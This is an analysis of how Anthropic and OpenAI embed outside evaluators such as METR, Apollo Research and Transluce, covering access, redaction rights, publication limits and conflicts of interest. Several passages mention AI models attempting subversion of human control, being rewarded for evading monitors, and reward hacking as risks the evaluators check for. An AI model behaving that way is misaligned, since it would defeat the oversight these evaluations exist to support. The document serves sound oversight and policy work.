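All the embedded teams whose working conditions are public use the company's equipment or infrastructure. This protects the company's secrets but probably also makes it easier for the company to see which files evaluators open and what they test. Bucknall and colleagues' worry about evaluators having to send every question through the company's interface is stronger when the company also owns the evaluator's laptop. Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests on OpenAI's models, which gives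 it more choice of method but doesn't hide its choices from OpenAI.

### Who chooses the questions

An evaluator with generous access can still end up answering an easy question. Apollo Research had some protection against this because it published its questions before OpenAI announced the pilot. On 1 October, its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. These claims match the pilot's four questions almost exactly, so outsiders can compare what Apollo wanted to know with what it eventually manages to answer.

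However, the claims are worded broadly, and the access is selective. Apollo's team provides about two person-years of work, spread over training, testing, internal use and monitoring. One claim is that the model *never* attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo could find an attempt in a selection of records, but it would need records of all internal use to rule one out. Apollo's later complaint that OpenAI was confining it to part of one model's training is therefore important, although OpenAI disputes it.

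Apollo wants embedded evaluators to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Cotra thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not usually make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether its training merely taught it to game the benchmark.

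Apollo's list partly answers this objection because each claim is specific enough to be disproved. Embedded staff could find a training task that rewarded a model for evading its monitors, and one clear example would disprove the claim that training gave the model no incentive for subversion. Confirming the claims is much harder. A clean record of internal use is reassuring only if the monitors would have noticed attempted subversion, and judging that requires the methods that Cotra considers immature. The early pilots are therefore better suited to finding faults than to certifying that there are none, and an evaluator that promises certification is probably overpromising.

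Transluce will study the narrower question of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the intended task. This bears directly on Cotra's concern about misleading benchmarks. The study also looks manageable in six weeks, because Transluce has tests and past transcripts to examine and does not have to judge the company as a whole.

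### How closely Anthropic has kept to its pledge

The published terms for METR come close to what Amodei promised. The six staff have company equipment, a workspace, and similar access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, which is nearly what the open letter's signatories asked for.

METR's first results also suggest that the access is real. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Readers lose a lot by this, but it also implies that METR saw material valuable to a competitor, which a company would hardly show to an ordinary outside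 tester. The report was also uncomfortable publicity, as NPR wrote that it had raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously.

Deep access did not answer all of METR's questions. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about it. This should temper expectations of embedding evaluators, because when a company's own staff are unsure what their data mean, an outsider who sees the same data may be unsure too.

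Anthropic pledged to embed more than one evaluator, and it is less clear whether it has done so. In its October announcement, it used the phrase "employee-like access" for METR but described SecureBio and Accenture only as evaluators it was working with. It had presented the Accenture partnership, in which Anthropic pays for the work, as an important step towards embedding. So far, Anthropic has explicitly said that access has begun only for METR.

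A week after the METR announcement, the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security. The METR report, which came two weeks later, supports a qualified yes. An outside team learned things that the public could not, and published a conclusion that worried people. But oversight usually also means that somebody can require a change, and neither METR's access nor its right to publish gives it that power.

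Anthropic has compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The daily routine is similar, but bank examiners work for public regulators and have a legal right to be there, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic seems to recognise this gap. According to EconoTimes, it has set itself a target of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. In its September announcement, Anthropic also wrote that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability but help to make it more verifiable. Making accountability more verifiable is a more modest aim than oversight, and the METR arrangement comes closer to achieving it.

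### Where OpenAI's terms fall short

The clearest evidence that OpenAI has not yet met Altman's pledge comes from one of its partners, Transluce. Transluce wrote that embedding will let its staff see internal information that outside evaluators have not generally had, but that the access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Its staff can ask for more access as they go along, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

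Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and had no Slack.

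The lack of Slack access probably matters more than some of the access OpenAI did grant. Formal documents record what a team decided, while messages may show that an engineer had doubts about a safety test, or that a monitor had been failing for a week before anyone wrote a report. Messages also contain personal matters and business unrelated to safety, so a company could reasonably exclude private conversations or give access only to the channels of the teams under study. But OpenAI's own risk assessors presumably use Slack every day, so giving an evaluator no access at all fails the open letter's test.

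Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI's programme exists, thinks the company chose credible partners for valuable investigations, and notes that it acted voluntarily. But he objects that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but did not mention the much stronger pledge of 12 September. This looks to him like a company walking back its promise, although he hopes that he is wrong and that the pilot will lead to fuller access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Their view deserves some weight because they know from experience what a safety employee there can see.

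OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing key safety claims. Both statements may be true, and Anthropic also wrote in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see. But Altman's pledge set its own standard by comparing evaluators with employees, and OpenAI can apply it without an industry body because it already knows what its employees can see.

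Transluce and OpenAI both intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, based on broader and deeper access. They have not settled the details, so Transluce may still be hoping for a renewal while it writes its report on OpenAI's tests.

The pilots are a considerable improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 defined confidential information so broadly that it included "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". An evaluator bound by such a clause could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to. Transluce, by contrast, has published its main terms. OpenAI can still refuse its requests for access, but Transluce will report which requests were approved, which were declined, and how this affected Transluce's own conclusions.

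OpenAI's terms are better than those METR had in June but worse than those METR has at Anthropic. They do not yet match what Altman promised.

### What is still unclear about ending access and raising concerns

The published terms give the least information about what happens if the relationship breaks down. Transluce lists terms on access, payment, the choice of staff, disagreements and publication, but none on ending the pilot early. OpenAI's published protocols have headings for scoping, the on-site environment, oversight and disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but none for termination. EconoTimes' account of the Anthropic arrangement doesn't mention an end date or a notice period.

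It is unclear whether either company may remove an evaluator without giving a reason, how quickly it could do so, and whether the evaluator could keep its notes and publish unfinished work. These details matter more for embedded evaluators than for remote ones. A remote evaluator that loses access to a model keeps the results stored on its own computers, but an embedded team that works on company devices could lose most of its evidence when it returns them.

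Transluce can raise disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions with a contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate them to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, through which the OpenAI Foundation's board exercises independent oversight. If those steps fail, Transluce can also take its concerns directly to the committee. This right is valuable because it lets an outside organisation bypass the managers whose work it is examining.

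But Transluce describes this as a process for disputes about the pilot. It is unclear whether Transluce's staff could also use the process to report wrongdoing unrelated to the pilot, and the published terms don't mention the company's hotline or protection for anyone who reports. The public accounts of METR's access to Anthropic leave the same questions open. Anthropic includes reporting incidents in its general description of embedding, but acknowledges that there are no standards for how evaluators should report what they find.

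### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

Leaders of three other companies have publicly supported embedding evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum letter cites September posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of SpaceX, alongside those by Amodei and Altman. It does not cite a post from Meta.

A post commits a company to much less than an agreement does, and the letter identifies no evaluator working inside Google, Microsoft or SpaceX. Google and Meta have given an outsider some access to unreleased work through the pilot that METR began in February 2026, and a negotiator can ask either company to start from what it granted then. That access was not embedding, however, and neither Microsoft nor SpaceX took part in the pilot. Anyone assessing a claim that one of these four companies has followed Anthropic and OpenAI should look for the evaluator's name,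 a start date and a list of the systems and staff the evaluator can access.

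## Settling what the evaluator may publish

Evaluators who work inside a company read a lot of confidential material, so their agreement has to specify how much of it they may disclose. The company normally sees the report before the public does. Agreements differ on what the company may then do to the report, and readers of the published version can't always tell what was allowed.

### Four kinds of control over a report

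A publication veto lets the company stop a report altogether. A redaction right lets it remove either any non-public information or only the kinds that the agreement names. A company may also control what an evaluator can repeat from conversations with its staff.

| The company may | A reader can still learn | The evaluator may disclose, if the agreement allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Veto the report | Whatever the company lets through, which may be nothing | That the report needed approval, or that the company blocked one |
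| Redact any non-public information | The conclusions, if the company leaves them in, and some of the evidence | That the company made redactions, and whether the findings depend on them |
| Redact only named kinds of information | The conclusions and all the evidence outside those kinds | Which kinds are missing, and how this affects the findings |
| Control the use of what staff said | Facts that the company confirms or that the evaluator can prove another way | That the company declined to confirm something |

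A veto can distort the public record even if the company rarely uses it. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reports, four of them critical, and the company blocks two of the critical ones. The share of critical reports that readers see falls from 40% (four of ten) to 25% (two of eight). Outsiders won't know that two reports are missing unless the evaluator may disclose that the company blocked them.

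A right to edit the text raises a similar problem. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR disclosed this in a note at the top. The sign-off meant that Anthropic could not attribute to METR a view that METR rejected. But readers cannot spot an edited sentence the way they can spot a redaction that the evaluator has marked with a gap.

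Companies don't always use the powers they have. Anthropic held a veto over METR's review of 20 October 2026 but made no redactions. Two weeks later, it did use a redaction right on another METR report. Even an unused veto can do harm, because an evaluator that knows about it may soften a draft before the company reads it.

An evaluator may also report no redactions even though the company has left out evidence it relied on. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, it found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. Yet the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

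A general right to redact non-public information could amount to a veto unless the agreement exempts the evaluator's conclusions. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so the company could in principle remove the evaluator's findings.

METR, which has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, publishes the principles it follows when working with companies. Under the approach to transparency it set out on 14 October 2026, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. Readers can use these disclosures to judge how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't see the missing evidence.

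### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, is the fullest public example of a general redaction right in use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units companies use to meter model use, which METR spent mostly on data analysis.

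*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR got better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. It drew its evidence from records and interviews, and did not test the unreleased models itself or ask to.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate, and its team did not all agree on the central figure. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain too.

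Readers can follow part of the reasoning. Anthropic maintains its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

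A reader could reasonably infer either a slight acceleration or a near tripling from the benchmarks alone. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that readers cannot see. That evidence can't have made the estimate very precise, because METR's own range, from 1.3 to 3, is about as wide as the range from the benchmarks.

### What METR could and could not discuss

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR had seen but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.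 It said that the table and notes elsewhere in the report covered every redaction important to its conclusions.

Such a table helps readers compare each conclusion with the missing evidence. The benchmark estimate is the easiest to check, since METR could publish results that included unreleased models. The 80% figure is harder to check because outsiders can't see all the evidence METR used to choose between explanations for the speedup. One Anthropic researcher, for example, thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

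Readers are least able to judge whether the acceleration will continue. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that it had observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so the public has to trust METR on the conclusion that may matter most to a government deciding how quickly to act.

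Still, the redactions left in some awkward details. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but below a factor of 2. METR read the private version, in which, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, a factor above 2 seemed plausible to it. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

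METR also published an unwelcome finding in a companion report, under the same general redaction right. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had been using its redactions mainly to protect its reputation, it would probably have removed passages like these first, so its stated reason, keeping useful information from competitors, is more believable.

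Anthropic also limited the report in a way that a rule on redactions would not cover. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there was nothing to redact, and readers know about the check only because METR disclosed that Anthropic had dropped it. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a reason to read its fairly restrained comments on the redactions with some care.

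### Which terms governed the November report

METR probably did the work for the November report mainly under an earlier agreement, rather than under the embedding terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Nine of the eleven weeks had passed by then, and METR had already mentioned "an unpaid agreement for AI R&D assessment" in its note on Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September.

The redaction rights differ too. For the November report, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Under the October terms, according to EconoTimes, it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The Japanese editor Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis under those terms. But Anthropic still held a veto over METR's review of 20 October, five days after the announcement. The old and new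 terms evidently overlapped, so a report's publication date doesn't reliably show which terms applied to it.

However, METR applied its 14 October approach to transparency to the November report, so at least some newer terms may have carried over. If the earlier agreement did govern the redactions, the November report is evidence of how Anthropic uses a broad right to redact, and there is no evidence yet of how it will use the narrower one. Much will depend on what counts as "sensitive". If the word covers anything that might help a competitor, Anthropic could remove much the same evidence again.

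### Anthropic's letter to Parliament

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report and asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers, and that Anthropic could not give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted information.

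White wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Anthropic regards this as a trade-off that it continues to assess. White also wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

That agreement gives METR's conclusion some support, because Anthropic's staff have seen the evidence and could have disputed METR's reading of it. But it does not replace an outside check, because the conclusion supported the company's public position. Anthropic's chief executive had been warning about the speed of AI progress since September, and a report of rapid progress is not clearly bad for a company that sells AI models.

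The refusal goes further than the redactions did. Redacting a public report keeps evidence from competitors, but a parliamentary committee doesn't compete with Anthropic. White didn't offer a confidential briefing or a supervised reading of the full text, either of which might have served the committee without publishing anything. Anthropic may fear leaks, and sharing the report with one country's committee might set a precedent for others. Even so, a legislature deciding whether to regulate AI research now has the same incomplete report as everybody else. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which would replace a request the company can decline with a legal demand.

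### Statements by the company's own staff

Interviews with employees are among the main benefits of working inside a company, but an evaluator may not be free to publish what it hears in them. Apollo Research has accepted such a limit in its pilot at OpenAI. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the finding independently.

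Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor failed for a week in October. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to the failure, or it can look for the gap in the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo is not allowed to publish the engineer's account. It may report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has some merit. An employee can misremember or know only part of the story, and an evaluator that publishes hearsay as fact will lose the trust of both the company and its readers. The right to report a refusal also puts some pressure on OpenAI, because readers may assume the worst.

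Its weakness is that both routes to publication depend largely on OpenAI, which controls the attestation and access to most of the records that could prove the fact without one. The narrower Apollo's access, the more it will have to rely on attestations. Asking for one may also reveal who spoke, especially if only a few approved employees knew about the monitor. An engineer who realises this may say less, and if Apollo therefore doesn't know what to ask about, there will be no refusal to disclose to readers.

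Apollo's terms on written evidence are better. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It plans two public reports, each covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess.

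Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, with two restrictions. OpenAI can see the report before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce can publicly say if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also cannot publish any results about internal-only models.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may keep more from readers than the redactions do, because it removes a whole subject. The main reason for bringing evaluators inside was the danger from models that a company uses before releasing them. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models and badly on an unreleased one, its public report could include only the finding about the released models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so someone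 with authority would still learn of the problem, but the public can't check what the committee does with them.

A company can also gain some influence over a report by delaying its publication. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots have a heading on "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, this term usually means that a researcher delays publication while the developer fixes a flaw. A short delay is sensible, but an agreement should limit it, because a company could otherwise hold back a critical report until the model is out of date.

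### Secrecy and open evidence

Anthropic's case for secrecy is unusually strong when the subject is the speed of AI research. If rapid progress is a danger, a report detailing how one company achieved it could make the danger worse. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, made this argument after METR's report came out. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

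Allowing some redaction also has a practical benefit, because companies would probably show evaluators much less without it. METR saw training metrics, forecasts for a future model and benchmark scores for unreleased ones, and few companies would share these if they expected them to be published. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting a report at all.

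Anthropic decides what would help its competitors, but it also benefits commercially from keeping the same material secret. An outsider cannot tell a redaction that prevents a dangerous race from one that protects a business advantage. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for open evidence in September. Cotra thinks the field most needs far more concrete evidence about the risk of losing control of AI and about how companies manage that risk. Outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should not also have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. To avoid that, they need to be able to read the evidence and form their own views.

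Cotra expects publication to have three benefits. Companies would learn from one another in enough detail to copy what works, which is difficult to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from going fast, could take a proper part in setting safety standards. Other experts could also judge the evaluators, so a company could not easily get away with hiring a friendly one.

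Cotra's argument conflicts with Anthropic's on the first of these benefits, since Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence and Anthropic redacts evidence to prevent this. Both can be right about different material. If a company publishes how its monitoring failed, its competitors can fix the same weakness, and everyone is a little safer. Publishing which research methods sped up work the most would mostly help competitors go faster. This suggests that agreements should protect information about how to build more capable models, but make it much harder to redact evidence about safeguards and incidents.

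Some evidence would be hard to sort in this way. Details of bottlenecks, for example, could help a competitor, but they would also help the public judge how soon AI might improve itself without human involvement. A second group of experts could check METR's reasoning against the full evidence without publishing that evidence. Anthropic has not offered the British committee even this confidential access.

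Cotra accepts that perfect openness is impossible because some material must be redacted and evaluators have limited time. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. The question is therefore how much to withhold, and the company should have to give a specific reason for each redaction.

### How to recognise a restricted report

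A reader should begin with what the evaluator has written about its independence. METR put the terms at the top of its September summary and its November report. If a report has no such note, the reader should assume the company could have changed the text. Transluce has promised to document its conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on the minimum conditions for independent evaluations. This should make its conditions easier to compare with other evaluators' conditions.

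An evaluator's statement that no redactions affected its conclusions is informative if the evaluator had the right to reveal them. Readers can't infer anything from the silence of an evaluator that had no such right. Even an evaluator with the right may set a high bar for using it, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

Readers can also try to reach the main conclusion from the published evidence alone. The evidence in METR's November report supports an acceleration of some kind, but doesn't fully support METR's view of what caused it or whether it will continue. If an evaluator states a conclusion much more confidently than the published evidence allows, the reader is relying on the evaluator's judgement, and should ask how good that judgement has been.

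Missing subjects are harder to spot than missing evidence. The best way to find them is to compare the report with what the evaluator announced beforehand. Apollo published four questions, for example, so readers can check whether its report covers them, and they already know that Transluce's report will leave out internal-only models. If a report quotes no employees, or repeats only official company statements, the evaluator may have been working under an attestation rule.

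Criticism of the company is a good sign, though a report can be critical and still heavily redacted, as METR's was in November. It is a better sign when the evaluator shows readers what changed after the company replied. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence Anthropic presented was inadequate to establish its conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. Among other faults, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR then published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that people read the original.

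## Checking an evaluator for conflicts of interest

The more evidence a company redacts, the more readers depend on the evaluator's judgement, and the more they need to know what might bias it. A conflict of interest is a financial, personal or institutional interest that could bias that judgement. Having one is not misconduct, and it may not affect the report. A check can show that an evaluator had a reason to be lenient or harsh, but rarely that the evaluator acted on it.

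### A procedure for one report

Checking one report at a time makes sense, because an evaluator with no ties to OpenAI may have several to Anthropic. The checker first lists the people who did the work, the managers who could change the text, and the evaluator's directors and main donors. The checker then lists everyone who could gain or lose from the findings, including the company, its investors and its competitors, looks for ties between the two lists, and chooses a remedy for each tie.

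| Tie | Where to look | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Access agreement; independence note in the report; the evaluator's accounts | Refuse payment, or accept only costs that don't depend on the result |
| Free computing | The same documents; the value at list price, on request | Pay for it, or publish its value |
| Equity | Signed declarations from staff, covering their households; announcements of investment in the evaluator | Sell the shares, or take the person off the work |
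| Donors with stakes in AI companies | Donor lists; foundations' tax returns; investment announcements | Disclose the stake, limit the donor's share of income, or refuse the gift |
| Other business with the company | Press releases; product plans; customer lists | Separate the teams, stop selling to the company for a period, or use another evaluator |
| Staff moving between the two | CVs; credits in company reports; a direct question about job talks | Waiting period, or take the person off the work |
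| Friendships and shared offices | Signed declarations; office addresses | Take close friends off the work, move office, or add an outside reviewer |
| Hope of future work or access | Renewal terms; announced plans for a next phase | Guarantee access for a fixed period, and disclose any talks about renewal |

A checker can answer only some of these questions from public records. American charities publish an annual tax return, but it usually omits donors' names and can appear more than a year after the money arrived. Private foundations must list their grants, so a checker can sometimes find a donation in the giver's records. Friendships and discussions about jobs do not appear in these records. Evaluators may also treat some of this information as secret. METR's confidentiality levels cover funding and relationships with AI companies, among other subjects (METR, 2026). Only whoever commissions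 an evaluation, not an ordinary reader, can insist on signed answers.

The declarations also need to be recent. The University of Michigan requires its researchers to disclose outside interests at least once a year, and within 30 days of any change. That would be too slow for embedded evaluators, since Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks. Under a better rule, evaluators would declare their interests at the start, before the company sees a draft, and on publication, and would report any job approach immediately.

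METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a useful test for deciding whether a tie matters, quoted by the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and what the person involved contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think. A commissioning body could ask an actual outsider instead.

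Disclosure is the easiest remedy but the weakest, because the conflict remains and readers have to guess how far to discount the findings. Recusal, or taking the person off the work, is better if somebody else can do it. Waiting periods address the conflict that arises when an evaluator might later work for the company. In the United States, a senior bank examiner who oversaw a bank for at least two of their last twelve months in the post may not take paid work from it for a year after leaving. Anthropic often compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and an access agreement could copy this rule.

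### What AEF-1 requires and what its critic says it misses

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is the closest thing to a common set of rules, and evaluators helped write its rules on their own independence. The Forum's members are evaluators and research groups. SecureBio co-developed AEF-1, and METR's *Careers* page lists it among the standards METR contributed to.

The standard forbids the company under test from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It handles lesser ties mainly through disclosure. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a checklist covers specific ones, such as shareholdings and people on the evaluation who also work for the company or a direct competitor.

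The evaluator SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its results, and it discloses in every public report whether it received any funding. Developers may identify confidential business information for redaction, but they may not conceal unfavourable findings.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes. In its satirical example, a man called Andy leaves an AI company and gives his shares to his sister, who still works there. He founds an evaluator with money from the charity of their father, who is an investor in the company. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares. Andy worries that a harsh report would lose him the job and any future access. None of the specific questions in the checklist would reveal any of this.

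That careful wording is necessary. Andy would still have a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which plainly include a job offer. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, and Andy could truthfully answer "No" to the one about simultaneous employment.

AEF-1's question about employment covers only current jobs, so it misses people who have just left a company, have just finished consulting for one, or are negotiating a job. Recent employment would be easy to add, because other fields already cover it. The scientific journal PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

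Bak-Coleman gives three real examples of evaluators with ties to the companies they evaluated. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the evaluations and infrastructure for the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI and other companies. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o, whose system card lists him as a contributor. One of the evaluators behind METR's November report on Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

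The last case is the most serious because the company under assessment could reward the evaluator directly. However, Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR told readers more than the checklist's employment question required. Whether METR should also have taken the person off the work depends on when the talks began and what the person contributed. The assessment team was small, so one person could have done much of the work.

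People who move the other way, from a company to an evaluator, are less of a worry. A former employee may still own shares in the company or have friends there, but may also hold a grudge against it, and will know where to look for problems. Researchers from Anthropic and Google joined METR in September 2026, while the Anthropic assessment was under way. Readers should know whether any of them worked on the assessment, and whether those from Anthropic still held its shares. A sensible rule might require evaluators to disclose where they worked in the past four years but bar them from assessing a former employer only for the first year, because a four-year bar would exclude too many of the people who understand these systems.

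AEF-1's rule on control also has a gap, because it covers only the company under test. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse, without breaking the rule. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. When a panel discusses a product, a member with ties to a company that has a competing product may join the discussion but not vote.

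Bak-Coleman also finds AEF-1 too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues. The checklist could cover cases like Andy's gift of shares to his sister by asking about the interests of relatives and close friends.

His objections about donors and future access are harder to resolve with a better form. He argues that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it cannot deal with companies using the prospect of future access to influence current evaluations. A form could ask about donors' stakes, though the evaluator may not know the answer. No form can stop an evaluator from wanting to be invited back, and even a moderate fear of losing access can discourage candour, which only the terms of access can change.

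### Money, free computing and donors

METR refuses payment from companies, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, so METR can afford to refuse the money and could survive a dispute with any one company.

Free computing is harder to dismiss as a conflict of interest, because METR uses the tokens that companies give it for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company supplied tokens only for testing its own model, it would just be providing what the evaluation needs, but tokens for METR's general research are closer to a donation. METR could remove much of the doubt by publishing the tokens' value at list price and paying for those it uses on work unrelated to the donor.

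For some engagements with for-profit firms, SecureBio asks the firm to cover the cost of running the assessment, and for others it accepts no payment. An evaluator that is paid only its costs has no profit to protect, but it can still come to depend on the money if those costs include salaries.

Donations can create a conflict of interest, depending on where the donors' money comes from. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, METR's published list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant when it announced its first large funding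 round in 2021.

It is unclear which way such a tie would push METR. An investor gains if Anthropic does well, but Tallinn has spent years warning that AI could destroy humanity, and a donor with that fear may value an alarming report more than a reassuring one. Bak-Coleman thinks the public has to be able to trust the structure whatever the individuals intend, so he rejects the reply he expects, that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Evaluators could at least state in each report which of their large donors have held stakes in the company being evaluated.

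An evaluator can also have a conflict of interest over money it only hopes to receive. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, which it estimates could come to $37.8 billion. The pledge named no recipients, so any safety organisation may hope to be one. METR's rule against gifts from employees of frontier AI companies would stop the founders from donating directly while they work at Anthropic. It is less clear whether the rule covers a foundation that they endow and other people run. Evaluators should say in advance whether they would take such money.

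### Products, investments and consulting

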